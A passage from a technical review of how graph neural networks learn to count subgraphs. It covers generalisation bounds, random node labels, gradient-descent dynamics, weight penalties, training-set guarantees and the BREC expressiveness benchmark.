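Counting 2-edge stars in ten-node graphs shows the difference. There are 12,005,168 such unlabelled graphs, and colour refinement separates the vast majority of them, so the recalling network has a pseudo-dimension of about 12 million. The adding network needs only the colours after one round, which are the degrees 0 to 9, so its pseudo-dimension is at most 11. Ten training graphs can be enough for it, one for each degree $r$ from 0 to 9, in which all ten nodes have degree $r$. The star count of each graph is $10\,w_r$, which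 determines $w_r$. These ten weights give the right count for every other ten-node graph, whereas the recalling network would have stored only the ten training answers.

For patterns such as triangles, the adding network also needs colours that identify each node's neighbourhood, which usually takes more rounds. The number of possible colours grows very quickly with each round. In unlabelled graphs with at most six neighbours per node, it rises from 924 after two rounds to about 14 trillion after three. After four rounds, ZINC has about twelve times as many colours as molecules, so the colour bound can't explain why networks trained on most of the molecules counted accurately in the rest.

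Pellizzoni and colleagues derive a different bound for their colour-coding procedure for trees. It depends on the number of distinct intermediate results the procedure produces, which can be far smaller than the number of colours if the pattern is rare or occurs only on a few kinds of node. This comes closer to explaining how a network could count patterns in molecules that weren't in its training data, but they don't compute the bound for any of the datasets.

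Earlier work used the VC dimension, the counterpart of the pseudo-dimension for yes/no predictions. *WL meet VC* (2023) proves tighter bounds for graphs with few node colours, and finds that storing the weights with more bits raises the VC dimension. *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024) proves that even a network with one layer and a single weight has infinite VC dimension on graphs of unlimited size, so having few weights does not guarantee a small sample complexity. This result is compatible with the colour bound, which is finite only if the number of colours is finite and the readout is a plain sum.

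### Power beyond what the task needs

Colour bounds treat two graphs as either the same or different. *Graph Representational Learning* (Maskey, Paolino and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how different they are. It builds a tree for each node from its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. The distance between two graphs is the least change needed to turn one graph's collection of trees into the other's. This distance is zero for the two triangles and the hexagon, but becomes positive if each node also carries the number of triangles through it.

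They assume that graphs at a small distance tend to have the same label. For a network trained on $N$ graphs, they then prove a bound of the form

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \frac{\text{complexity}}{N^{2\alpha}} + C\,\xi, \qquad 0 < \alpha < \tfrac14,$$

leaving out constants. The complexity depends on the size of the weights, the width of the layers and the largest degree. The constant $C$ reflects how fast the labels change with distance. The last quantity, $\xi$, is the distance from the most isolated test graph to its nearest training graph, so one unusual test graph is enough to make it large.

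Suppose that the labels depend only on cycles of length 3 and 4. A network that receives these cycle counts at each node has exactly the power the task needs. With fewer counts, the term $\xi$ in the bound stays the same, although the training error may be higher, so adding power up to what the task needs generally preserves the guarantee. Graphs that agree on everything relevant may still differ in their 7-cycles, so adding counts of 5-, 6- and 7-cycles can increase the distance $\xi$ but not reduce it, and the bound can get worse.

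To test this, Maskey and colleagues generated 3,000 random graphs and labelled each by whether its total number of 3-cycles and 4-cycles was above or below the median. The table covers their random graphs with independent edges and gives the accuracy on new graphs. The two local networks store vectors for pairs of nodes and exchange messages only between nearby pairs.

| Network | Test accuracy |
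|---|---|
| Message passing | 84.9% |
| Message passing, given 3-cycle counts | 86.6% |
| Message passing, given 3- and 4-cycle counts | 97.9% |
| Message passing, given counts of cycles up to length 7 | 96.6% |
| Subgraph network | 86.2% |
| Local 2-GNN | 85.4% |
| Local folklore 2-GNN | 84.5% |

All seven networks were over 99% accurate on their training graphs. This includes plain message passing, which cannot count triangles in general, so high training accuracy does not show that a network is counting.

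The comparison between cycles up to length 4 and up to length 7 is the cleanest test of the theorem. Performance was 1.3 percentage points lower with the unneeded counts. The jump to 97.9% comes from supplying the right counts as input, so the network only has to add them up. The three networks that had to find the cycles themselves did about as well as plain message passing, despite their greater expressive power.

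By contrast, I²-GNN was far more accurate than message passing on Huang and colleagues' node-level benchmark after training on only 1,500 graphs. The form of the training data may explain the difference. Those graphs have about 19 nodes each, which gives roughly 28,000 known counts, one per node. Each of Maskey and colleagues' graphs gives only one yes or no answer, so many more wrong rules fit the data.

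On real datasets, Maskey and colleagues found that accuracy fell as test graphs got further from the training set. They also replaced an increasing share of the labels in three datasets with random ones. The networks could still fit the training labels, but test error rose sharply. So how well a network of fixed expressive power generalises from a fixed number of examples depends on whether the labels follow from the structure of the graphs.

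### What the bounds leave open

Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, link power and generalisation through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of networks can fit random labels of +1 and −1. Take $m$ training graphs that colour refinement sorts into $p$ groups, where graphs in a group have identical colours. A message-passing network must give the same output to every graph in a group, so it cannot fit labels that differ within one. For outputs between −1 and 1, this leads to

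$$\text{Rademacher complexity} \;\le\; \sqrt{p/m}.$$

The same bound holds for any architecture if we use the test that limits its power. With 10,000 graphs in 100 groups, the bound is 0.1. A stronger test splits the graphs into at least as many groups, so the bound rises or stays the same.

The bound gives no information on molecules. Colour refinement separated all the different molecules in the seven datasets of Pellizzoni and colleagues, so $p = m$ and the bound is 1, the largest value possible for such outputs. A stronger network can't have more groups than graphs, so extra power doesn't raise the bound on the datasets where people most often use these networks. At the other extreme, all 3-regular graphs of one size form a single group. The bound is then as small as it can be, but message passing can't learn anything that distinguishes those graphs.

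Carrasco and colleagues cover only yes/no classification of whole graphs and leave experiments to future work. They conclude that more power brings a higher risk of overfitting. But their result is an upper limit on the gap between training and test error, and a higher limit for one network doesn't show that its actual gap is larger. Similarly, the bounds above guarantee that a certain amount of data is enough, but training may need far less. The limits are also often very loose. An error rate can never exceed 1, but the bound of Maskey and colleagues is around $10^4$ on real datasets, and that of an older method is around $10^{16}$. Maskey and colleagues describe such bounds as qualitative guidelines.

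*Towards Bridging Generalization and Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Geerts and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the conflict between theory, which predicts that powerful networks will overfit, and practice, where some of them generalise well. In counting, a network with too little expressive power has high error on both training and test graphs, so the small gap between the two errors is of little use.

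### How labels reveal a triangle

Giving every node its own label, usually a random number, takes little compute and lets message passing approximate any function on graphs up to a fixed size, including every subgraph count.

Take the triangle with nodes a, b and c and a fourth node d joined to c, and label the nodes A, B, C and D. In each round, every node sends its neighbours the list of labels that it received in the round before, starting with its own label:

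1. After one round, a has B, C; b has A, C; c has A, B, D; and d has C.
2. After two rounds, b has B, C, A, B, D and c has B, C, A, C, C.
3. In the third round, a receives the lists of b and c. Its own label A appears in each of them, so it appears twice in total. Node d receives only the list of c, which doesn't contain D.

A label can return to its node after exactly three rounds only by going around a triangle, which it does once in each direction. So a lies in one triangle and d in none. *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-layer construction based on the same idea to prove that labels let message passing detect triangles.

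A version with numbers is closer to what a network computes. Give each node a random label $x_v$ of +1 or −1, let three layers compute $A^3x$, and output

$$\frac16 \sum_v x_v\,(A^3x)_v.$$

The product of two different nodes' labels averages to zero, and each label squared is 1. So only the diagonal entries of $A^3$ contribute to the average output, which is the exact number of triangles.

The estimate from a single set of random labels can be far off, however. On two triangles, each triangle contributes 4 if its three labels are the same, which happens with probability 1/4, and 0 otherwise. On the hexagon, the output ranges from −8 to 8, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.7. Averaging over 100 sets of labels reduces the typical error to about a quarter of a triangle on both graphs.

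### Learning to ignore the labels

The number of triangles doesn't depend on which node has which label, but a network has to learn this from examples. With the labels 1 to 6, the hexagon can be labelled in 60 different ways and the pair of triangles in 10. The 12 million graphs with ten nodes give $2^{45}$ labelled graphs, or about 35 trillion.

*On the Expressivity and Sample Complexity of Node-Individualized Graph Neural Networks* (Pellizzoni, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves that the VC dimension of a sufficiently large message-passing network equals the number of labelled graphs it can separate. Labelling nodes at random therefore multiplies the VC dimension by a factor that approaches $n!$ for graphs with $n$ nodes. Features that don't depend on the numbering of the nodes, such as random-walk probabilities or precomputed counts, raise it only by the number of additional graphs they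 separate.

To test this, they created four sets of 1,000 unlabelled graphs in which every node has three neighbours. The networks had to decide whether a graph contains a certain induced pattern. One of the patterns, $K_{2,3}$, consists of two nodes joined to the same three others. Some networks received the whole graph. Others worked on a copy of each node's neighbourhood, just large enough to contain the pattern, and answered yes if they found the pattern in any copy. The table gives the accuracy on new graphs.

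| Input | Node labels | Triangle | 4-cycle | 5-cycle | $K_{2,3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | none | 49% | 45% | 49% | 50% |
| Whole graph | random numbering | 60% | 61% | 50% | 60% |
| Whole graph | Tinhofer numbering | 62% | 61% | 47% | 62% |
| Neighbourhoods | none | 100% | 74% | 89% | 74% |
| Neighbourhoods | random numbering | 100% | 93% | 91% | 72% |
| Neighbourhoods | Tinhofer numbering | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% |

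With either numbering, the networks that received whole graphs were 100% accurate on their training graphs but at most 62% accurate on new ones. They had enough expressive power for the task, but they memorized the training graphs.

Working on neighbourhoods solves this because there are few distinct ones. A node with three neighbours can have none, one, two or three edges among them, so a network that detects triangles has only four cases to learn. The Tinhofer numbering reduces the number of cases further. It runs colour refinement and breaks each tie by giving one of the tied nodes a new colour. On many graphs, including most small irregular ones, every way of breaking ties leads to the same labelled graph. In a whole graph where every node has three neighbours, all nodes are tied at the start, which is probably why the numbering helped so little there.

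Labels can also lower accuracy where message passing works without them. On NCI1, a molecule classification dataset, Pellizzoni and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 83.8% without labels and 67.1% with random ones. Numbering only the nodes that colour refinement left tied gave 81.9%. On COLLAB-b, a set of unlabelled social networks, the same partial numbering raised accuracy from 56.1% to 79.5%.

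A common remedy is to draw new random labels every time the network processes a graph, so that it can't memorise them. According to Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, networks trained this way in earlier work by Abboud and colleagues needed many more rounds of training than a network without labels, and other studies found no consistent gain in accuracy. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues propose a method called SIRI, which trains the network to ignore which node got which label. It processes each graph twice with different random labels and adds the squared difference between the two sets of final node vectors to the training error. They apply this penalty only at the last layer because the middle layers must be able to tell the nodes apart. They prove that a network whose every layer ignores the labels is no more powerful than one without labels.

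One experiment tested SIRI on whether a node lies in a triangle, using 500 nodes with known answers for training, drawn from 100-node preferential-attachment graphs. On new graphs of the same kind, accuracy was 75.4% without labels, 74.9% with fresh random labels and 88.5% with SIRI. On denser graphs, where each new node connected to three existing nodes instead of two, accuracy was 53.7%, 57.0% and 78.2%, respectively.

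Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also redrew the labels 10,000 times for each node and checked whether the prediction changed. The network with fresh random labels and no penalty almost never changed its prediction, on training or test nodes. It had learned to ignore the labels rather than memorise them, so it did no better than a network without labels. SIRI's predictions were also stable, but it did use the labels. Still, 88.5% accuracy on a yes or no question is far from exact counting, and the training set was very small.

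Another way to reduce the need for data is to train on other graphs first. GPSE, a network that Cantürk and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts with 20 random numbers at each node. It learns to predict features that ordinary algorithms can compute for any graph, such as random-walk return probabilities and the number of cycles. These targets don't depend on the random numbers, so pretraining should teach the network to ignore them without using examples from the task itself. GPSE's output then serves as input for a second network.

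Franks, Eliasof and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Graph Foundation Models* that this usually helped the second network learn faster and made it more robust when training data were scarce. The benefit depended on the dataset, however, and in some cases it failed. Better predictions on such tasks also don't show that GPSE counts cycles correctly on graphs unlike those it was pretrained on.

### Random labels on larger graphs

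The theorem that message passing with labels can approximate any function holds only up to a fixed graph size. In *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026) ask what one network with fixed weights can compute on graphs of every size when its output is averaged over many random labellings. They study networks whose output changes only slightly when every label changes slightly, by an amount that doesn't depend on the size of the graph. These include networks that average messages or take their maximum, and networks that sum them if degrees are bounded.

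For such a network, one can round the random numbers to a finite set of values and keep the change in average output below any chosen tolerance. The same set works for graphs of every size, so in a large graph many nodes get the same rounded number, and the numbers no longer identify them.

Nerem and colleagues use this to construct pairs of graphs that the networks can't reliably separate. Each graph contains many blocks that are either two triangles or a hexagon, linked so that a labelling reveals the difference between the graphs only if it reveals the difference in every pair of blocks. The difference within a pair stays hidden if all six nodes of one block share a label and all six nodes of the other block share a label. With two label values, this happens with probability $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so with 10,000 pairs only about one labelling in 17,500 reveals the difference between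 the graphs. With four label values, 99% of labellings reveal it. Adding label values therefore helps far more than repeating the run, but for any fixed number of values, the network can't reliably separate the graphs once they are large enough. No network of this kind can therefore approximate every function on graphs of all sizes.

This doesn't rule out counting small patterns. The triangle formula above uses only the labels +1 and −1, and its average is exact on graphs of any size, although graphs with higher degrees need more labellings for the same accuracy. Nerem and colleagues prove that random labels let a network detect trees of a fixed size by colour coding. For a path with three edges, the labels take four values, and the four nodes in a given copy of the path all get different labels with probability $4!/4^4$, about 9%. After 50 labellings, the network misses an existing path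 at most 1% of the time and never detects one that doesn't exist, whatever the size of the graph.

In an experiment on triangles, a network that uses random numbers was trained on 20-node graphs in which every node has three neighbours. On 100-node graphs, it separated nodes in triangles from the others with an AUC of about 0.94, and rounding each random number to one of two values barely lowered this. Every node in the 100-node graphs also had three neighbours, so the test avoided the unfamiliar colours that make many networks fail on larger graphs.

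Nerem and colleagues also prove that some finite set of training graphs is enough for a network to be accurate on graphs of every size, if the network averages its node outputs and the target changes smoothly with a certain distance between graphs. The size of this set depends on how many graphs it takes for every possible graph to be close to at least one of them by that distance. They don't calculate that number for triangles or any other pattern.

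## Does training find counting weights when they exist?

If several rules fit the training graphs, gradient descent determines which one a network learns. For a network with one linear layer that counts edges, this can be worked out by hand.

### Counting edges with two weights

Let every node start with the value 1, and let the layer give node $v$ the output $a + w\,d_v$. The degrees in a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges add up to $2m$, so the readout returns

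$$a\,n + 2w\,m.$$

This equals $m$ for every graph only if $a = 0$ and $w = 0.5$. If all the training graphs are 3-regular, meaning that every node has three neighbours, then $m = 1.5n$ and the network is correct on all of them whenever $a + 3w = 1.5$. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, but only $a = 0$, $w = 0.5$ counts edges correctly in every graph.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the prediction. On these graphs, $w$ has three times the effect of $a$, so every step moves the weights along the direction $(1, 3)$. Training stops where this path meets the line $a + 3w = 1.5$. The table shows three starting points and the number of edges per node that the trained network predicts.

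| Starting $(a, w)$ | Final $(a, w)$ | 3-regular graphs (truth 1.5) | 6-regular graphs (truth 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | $(0.15, 0.45)$ | 1.5 | 2.85 |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(1.05, 0.15)$ | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| $(-0.1, 0.2)$ | $(0, 0.5)$ | 1.5 | 3 |

Only starting points with $w = 0.5 + 3a$ lead to the counting weights, and a random starting point almost never lies on that line. The errors also grow with density. On very dense graphs, the network in the first row misses about 10% of the edges, and the one in the second row misses about 70%.

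Most experiments in this field use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step separately. In this example, Adam moves both weights by equal amounts, so training that starts at $(0, 0)$ ends at $(0.375, 0.375)$, and the network predicts 2.63 edges per node on 6-regular graphs. The choice of optimiser therefore affects which wrong rule the network learns.

Yehudai and colleagues prove the general version for a layer with three weights: one for the node's own value, one for its neighbours' values and a constant. If all training graphs have the same ratio of nodes to edges, gradient descent with small steps ends at a solution that fails on other graphs, with probability 1 over the random starting weights. Training on graphs of many sizes does not help if the ratio stays the same.

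Once the ratio varies, only the counting rule fits, but training can take a long time to reach it. If half of the training graphs are 3-regular and half are 4-regular, all with the same number of nodes, gradient descent removes errors that have the same sign on both kinds of graph about 700 times as fast as errors with opposite signs. Starting from $(1, 0)$, it soon gets near $(1.06, 0.20)$, where the network predicts 1.67 and 1.87 edges per node instead of 1.5 and 2. After that, it improves slowly. Small remaining errors also grow on denser graphs. A network still off by 0.01 edges per node on the 3-regular graphs will be off by about 0.47 on 30-regular ones.

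### Penalties on large weights

A common way to choose among solutions that fit equally well is to penalise large weights. An L2 penalty, also called weight decay, adds up the squares of the weights, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values.

In the two-weight example, the solution with the smallest L2 penalty is $(0.15, 0.45)$, and gradient descent started at zero also ends there. Minimizing the L2 penalty never gives exactly the counting rule, because shifting a little weight from $w$ to $a$ always lowers the sum of squares. The extra constant in the network of Yehudai and colleagues makes the error slightly larger. With it, the solution with the smallest L2 penalty for 3-regular graphs predicts 2.73 edges per node on 6-regular graphs, where the true value is 3.

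The L1 penalty does select the counting rule here. Each unit of $w$ adds three times as much to the prediction as a unit of $a$, so using only $w$ reaches 1.5 with the smallest penalty. The sum of absolute values is 0.5 for $(0, 0.5)$ and 1.5 for $(1.5, 0)$. With a penalty of strength 0.1 and squared error per node, $w$ ends at 0.494 and $a$ at 0. This network undercounts edges by about 1% on graphs of every size and density.

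This seems to conflict with the main text of the paper by Yehudai and colleagues, where they write that the counting solution does not in general have the smallest L1 or L2 norm, so standard regularisation cannot reach it. In their appendix, they make an exception for L1, where the counting solution has the smallest norm whenever $2m > n$, that is, when the average degree is above 1. Every connected graph with at least three nodes meets this condition. The claim therefore holds for L2, but for L1 only on extremely sparse graphs.

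For deeper networks the evidence is less encouraging. The networks that made huge errors when counting edges on denser graphs had three layers and were trained with an L2 penalty but no L1 penalty. The researchers tuned the learning rate and the penalty, and chose when to stop training by the error on held-out small graphs. This check cannot favour the counting rule, because every solution that fits small graphs does equally well on the held-out ones.

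Removing the constants from the network does not solve the problem either. In the linear example, the weight on the node's own value acts as a constant, because that value is always 1. On seven real classification datasets, networks without constants were 63.8% accurate on large graphs, compared with 63.5% for ordinary ones.

### Failing to fit and fitting with the wrong rule

The edge-counting networks fitted their training graphs almost perfectly but learned the wrong rule. Experiments with 2-IGN, the network that stores a vector for every pair of nodes, suggest that training can also fail to find weights that fit even the training graphs.

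Chen and colleagues prove that 2-IGN can count stars of any size. Like GIN, it can compute each node's degree, apply a function to the degree and add up the results over all nodes. The table gives the best and median test errors on 3-edge stars across the five random seeds, again as the squared error divided by the variance.

| Network | Random graphs, best | Random graphs, median | Thinned regular graphs, best | Thinned regular graphs, median |
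|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.00016 | 0.00034 | 0.00037 | 0.00047 |
| Spectral network | 0.0024 | 0.0077 | 0.024 | 0.14 |
| 2-IGN | 0.00054 | 0.051 | 0.012 | 0.33 |

On random graphs, the best of five trained copies of 2-IGN has a typical error of 0.4 stars, and the median copy has an error of 4. On thinned regular graphs, these errors are 1.9 and 10 stars. GIN's median error is 0.4 stars or less on both sets. The five copies of 2-IGN had the same expressive power and differed only in the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights, so a single run is weak evidence of what the architecture can do.

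The errors on triangles suggest that some of the runs failed to fit the training graphs. On the random graphs, 2-IGN's median error for triangles was 0.99, while a linear function of the number of edges would have had an error of about 0.34. 2-IGN can compute such a function, since it can count edges by adding up the adjacency matrix, yet at least three of the five runs did worse. Chen and colleagues don't report training errors for these runs, so the failure to fit is an inference. They trained for only 100 passes through the data and used a fairly large learning rate of 0.1 for 2-IGN, so longer training or a lower learning rate might have reduced the error.

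They do report training errors for the property prediction task on ZINC. GIN's mean absolute error is 0.319 on the training molecules and 0.387 on new ones, so most of its error comes from failing to fit the training data. GraphSAGE has a much lower training error, 0.081, but an error of 0.398 on new molecules, so the rule it learned did not generalize.

More expressive networks did not always fit the training data better. PPGN is more expressive than any message-passing network, but its training error was 0.140, almost twice that of the message-passing network GatedGCN-E. The two networks also differ in size and in how they use bond types, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expressive power.

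### Does gradient descent reach the best fit?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization of Graph Neural Networks*, call it an open question whether more expressive power always leads to a lower training error. To analyse training, they remove the non-linear functions from the network. Training is still hard to analyse because the weights of different layers multiply each other and the training error is not a convex function of them.

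They prove that if training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, the training error $L$ approaches its lowest possible value $L^*$ at least exponentially fast:

$$L(T) - L^* \;\le\; \big(L(0) - L^*\big)\, e^{-4\lambda\sigma^2 T}.$$

Here $T$ is the training time. The number $\sigma$ depends on the graph and the node inputs, and $\lambda$ on the weights during training. The theorem is useful only if both stay above zero. If all weights start at zero, for example, $\lambda$ is zero and the network never learns. Both numbers were positive on Cora and Citeseer, two standard datasets for classifying nodes. Networks with ReLU units reached nearly zero training error at about the same rate as the linear ones.

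None of these experiments involved counting, but the theorem applies to one counting task. Node $v$ is an outer node of

$$\sum_{u \in N(v)} (d_u - 1)$$

The number of 2-edge stars in which $v$ is a leaf equals the number of two-step walks from $v$ minus the number of one-step walks. A two-layer linear network can compute this if it has skip connections, which pass the output of every layer directly to the final one. If every node starts with the value 1, the network's output is a weighted sum of a constant, the degree of $v$ and the number of two-step walks from $v$.

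For such networks, the condition on the graph is that none of these three quantities is a weighted sum of the other two across the labelled nodes. Then only one choice of the three coefficients fits the labels. If $\lambda$ also stays positive, training converges to that choice, which gives the right count on graphs of every size. A network with zero training error has therefore learned to count.

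On a regular graph, all three quantities are constant, so the condition fails. Another part of the theorem still guarantees that the training error falls to zero, but many choices of coefficients fit the data, as in the edge-counting example. The theorem does not cover 3-edge stars, because their number depends on the cube of the degree, which a linear network cannot compute.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How Graph Neural Networks Learn*, keep the non-linear functions but study extremely wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. They describe how each training step changes the prediction $f$ for any input $x'$, including inputs outside the training set:

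$$f_{t+1}(x') = f_t(x') + \eta \sum_{x} \Theta(x, x')\,\big(y(x) - f_t(x)\big).$$

The sum runs over the training examples $x$ with labels $y(x)$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The kernel $\Theta(x, x')$ measures how much a weight change that corrects the prediction for $x$ also changes the prediction for $x'$.

In the edge-counting example, the kernel between a $d$-regular and a $d'$-regular graph is $1 + dd'$ per pair of nodes, which is 10 between two 3-regular graphs and 19 between a 3-regular and a 6-regular one. Each correction on 3-regular graphs therefore changes the prediction on 6-regular graphs by 1.9 times as much. Starting from $(1, 0)$, the network initially predicts one edge per node on both. Correcting the prediction by 0.5 on 3-regular graphs raises it by 0.95 on 6-regular ones, which gives the 1.95 in the table, but the correct value is 3.

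In real networks, Yang and colleagues found that the kernel tends to line up with the adjacency matrix, so training corrects the predictions for neighbouring nodes in similar ways. This helps when neighbours usually have the same label and hurts when they don't. Neighbours' counts can differ widely. For example, a node in many triangles may be next to a node in none. But the experiments used ordinary node labels, so they don't show whether this effect makes counting harder to learn.

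Expressivity proofs construct one specific setting of the weights, which doesn't help training find the right ones. Ganesan compared such constructions with random weights for the task of finding duplicate database records. If two records share two attribute values, the records and the values form a 4-cycle, so finding these duplicates means detecting 4-cycles. The proof constructs a four-layer network that marks the record being checked. When Ganesan programmed this construction exactly, it gave the right answer for the marked record in both of the graphs used in the proof. In preliminary trials of the deeper constructions, the outputs of networks with random weights did not visibly differ between the two graphs. These networks were untrained, so the trials show only that training starts far from the solution in the proof.

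### Training sets that force the right rule

Results on training dynamics mostly address whether a network fits its training graphs. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) examines when a good fit guarantees the right answer on graphs of every size. Its theorem combines a carefully chosen training set with a penalty that stops the network's output from changing too fast.

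The theorem needs a distance between inputs, where an input is a graph or a node in a graph. It makes these assumptions:

- For any radius $r$, a finite set of inputs exists such that every possible input is within distance $r$ of one of them. Mathematicians call such a set a cover.
- The target changes by at most $B^*$ per unit of distance, and the network can approximate it as closely as desired.
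- For every setting of the weights, one can compute a number $B$ such that the network's output changes by at most $B$ per unit of distance. For an ordinary feed-forward network with ReLU units, the product of the norms of its weight matrices is such a number.

The training set is a cover with $N$ inputs. The training loss is the average absolute error on these inputs plus a penalty $\eta \max(0,\, B - B^*)$, which is zero unless the network's output could change faster than the target's. If the loss is small enough, the error is below a chosen $\varepsilon$ on every input, including those outside the training set.

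The proof compares any input $x$ with the nearest training input $x_i$. The network's output differs between $x$ and $x_i$ by at most $Br$, and the target differs by at most $B^*r$. If the average training error is at most $\varepsilon'$, the error on $x_i$ alone is at most $N\varepsilon'$. So the error on $x$ is at most

$$(B + B^*)\,r + N\varepsilon'.$$

The penalty keeps $B$ close to $B^*$, so a small $r$ and a small $\varepsilon'$ make the whole expression small. For $B^* = 1$ and an allowed error of 0.1, the theorem uses $r \approx 0.0083$. If the cover has 1,000 inputs and $\eta = 1$, the training loss must be below about 0.00003.

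Edge counting shows why the theorem needs both the cover and the penalty. Suppose a network predicts the number of edges per node from the average degree, for graphs with an average degree of at most 10. The correct answer rises by 0.5 for each unit of degree. With the penalty alone, a network trained on 3-regular graphs could still learn the wrong rule $(1.05, 0.15)$, because that rule changes more slowly than the target. Training graphs with average degrees 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 would rule it out, but without the penalty a flexible network could still make large errors between those degrees. With both, every average degree is within 1 of a training degree, and neither the prediction nor the correct answer can change by more than about 0.5 over that distance. The error is then at most about one edge per node, plus the training error, and more closely spaced training graphs lower this bound.

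Wittig and colleagues prove that networks that combine messages by mean, maximum, minimum or normalised sum can meet the conditions on the network and the cover. In general, though, their theorem shows only that a suitable training set exists, and finding one may take a lot of computation.

They construct the training set explicitly for one algorithm, Bellman–Ford, which finds the shortest distance from a marked source to every node. In each step, every node updates its distance to the smallest of its current distance and, for each neighbour, the neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting edge. A network that takes minimums needs one layer per step. To learn $K$ steps, it is enough to train on $K+1$ graphs, each a simple path, with an L1 penalty whose strength differs between layers. If the training loss is within $\varepsilon < 0.5$ of its minimum, the network predicts every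 $K$-step distance $x$ to within $\varepsilon(x+1)$, on graphs of any size. However, the penalty strength and the edge lengths in the training graphs grow exponentially with $K$.

In the experiments, networks with two or three layers learned two or three steps of the algorithm and were tested on graphs with up to 1,024 nodes. The table compares penalties by test error, averaged over three runs.

| Penalty | 64 nodes | 256 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
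|---|---|---|---|
| L1 with the theorem's layer weights | 0.0032 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Ordinary L1 | 0.0061 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 |
| L2 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.037 |

The error did not grow with graph size under either L1 penalty. With L2, the standard deviation across the three runs was larger than the average, probably because one run did much worse than the other two. The ranking of the penalties matches the edge-counting example, where L1 selects the right rule and L2 does not. Without a mark on the source, the network could not learn the task, with test errors between 0.82 and 0.99.

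### Do subgraph counts meet the conditions?

Raw counts over graphs of every size do not meet the conditions of the general theorem. Wittig and colleagues show this for node degrees, using complete graphs. Node degrees in complete graphs grow without limit as the graphs get larger. If the degree can change only at a limited rate with the distance between graphs, then no finite set of complete graphs covers all of them at small radii.

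The same reasoning applies to any subgraph count. If a finite set of graphs were a cover with radius $r$, and the count changed by at most $B^*$ per unit of distance, then no graph's count could exceed the largest count in the set by more than $B^*r$. But the number of triangles in a whole graph has no upper limit, even when degrees are limited, because a graph can contain any number of separate triangles.

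If degrees are limited, however, the counts at each node are limited too. In graphs with at most six neighbours per node, a node is the centre of at most 15 two-edge stars, and that number depends only on its degree, so a training set with one node of each degree from 0 to 6 covers every case. The true counts are whole numbers, so if the error at every node is below 0.5, rounding each node's output and adding up the results gives the exact total for a graph of any size. An ordinary readout adds up the outputs without rounding, so an error of 0.01 per node could add up to an error of 10 stars in a graph with 1,000 nodes.

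For triangles, the network also needs more expressive power than message passing has. If every node has a limited number of neighbours, only finitely many local neighbourhoods are possible. The argument should therefore extend to subgraph networks that count triangles at each node, although the training set might have to be very large. Wittig and colleagues work through shortest paths, spanning trees and dynamic programming, but not subgraph counts.

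Predicting a density instead of a count removes the obstacle that counts are unbounded. However, the density must still change gradually with the distance between graphs, and converting it back into a count magnifies the error.

A count that fails the conditions may still be learnable, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The number of edges has no upper limit, yet the single linear layer learns to count edges exactly from graphs with two different ratios of nodes to edges. Shortest distances also have no upper limit, and the Bellman–Ford result covers them by allowing the error to grow in proportion to the distance. A guarantee of that kind for subgraph counts would not ensure that predictions round to the right number, because larger counts could have larger errors.

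Even where the conditions hold, the theorem assumes that the network already has a low training loss. Wittig and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent will reach a loss that low, though it did in their shortest-path experiments, which used small networks and at most three steps of the algorithm.

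## Which tests separate a network that cannot count from one that has not learned to?

A network may miscount because no weights would make it count correctly, or because training did not find weights that would. The test error can be the same in both cases. For example, a message-passing network cannot detect whether a node lies in a triangle, whatever its weights, unless the nodes have labels. Yet Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found that such networks were about equally accurate with and without random labels until they changed the training loss with their SIRI method.

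One way to separate the two cases is to test the network on graphs for which theory gives a definite answer. Wang and Zhang (2024) introduced BREC, the main benchmark of this kind, in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness*. They warn that a network can score well on ordinary counting datasets by detecting another property that correlates with the count. BREC instead tests whether a network can tell very similar graphs apart.

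### How BREC works

BREC has 400 pairs of different graphs, none of which colour refinement can separate. They come in four groups:

- **Basic:** 60 pairs of ten-node graphs whose nodes don't all have the same degree.
- **Regular:** 140 pairs of regular graphs. 3-WL separates 50 of them. The other 90 are more symmetric, like the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, and 3-WL separates none of them.
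- **Extension:** 100 pairs of small graphs that 3-WL can separate but several weaker methods can't.
- **CFI:** 100 pairs with up to 198 nodes per graph, made with a construction by Cai, Fürer and Immerman that can defeat $k$-WL for any $k$. 3-WL separates 60 of them and 4-WL another 20.

Wang and Zhang train a new network for each pair and then test it on the same two graphs:

1. The network turns each graph into a vector of 16 numbers, using the same weights for both.
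2. Training pushes the two vectors to point in different directions. The loss is their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative.
3. After training, the researchers renumber the nodes of each graph at random 32 times and record the difference between the two graphs' outputs each time.
4. They check whether the average difference is large compared with its fluctuations. If $\bar d$ is the average of the 32 difference vectors and $S$ is their covariance matrix, they compute
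$$T^2 = 32\,\bar d^{\top} S^{-1}\, \bar d.$$
Random noise alone should push this above 72.34 only 5% of the time.
5. They repeat the calculation with renumbered copies of a single graph in place of the pair. Here $T^2$ must stay below 72.34, because any difference comes from rounding errors or from randomness in the network.

The last step matters because many of these networks' outputs differ only slightly. When Wang and Zhang called two graphs different if their outputs were more than 0.0001 apart, PPGN appeared to separate 392 of the 400 pairs, but it also separated 189 graphs from renumbered copies of themselves. With the full procedure, it separated 233 pairs.

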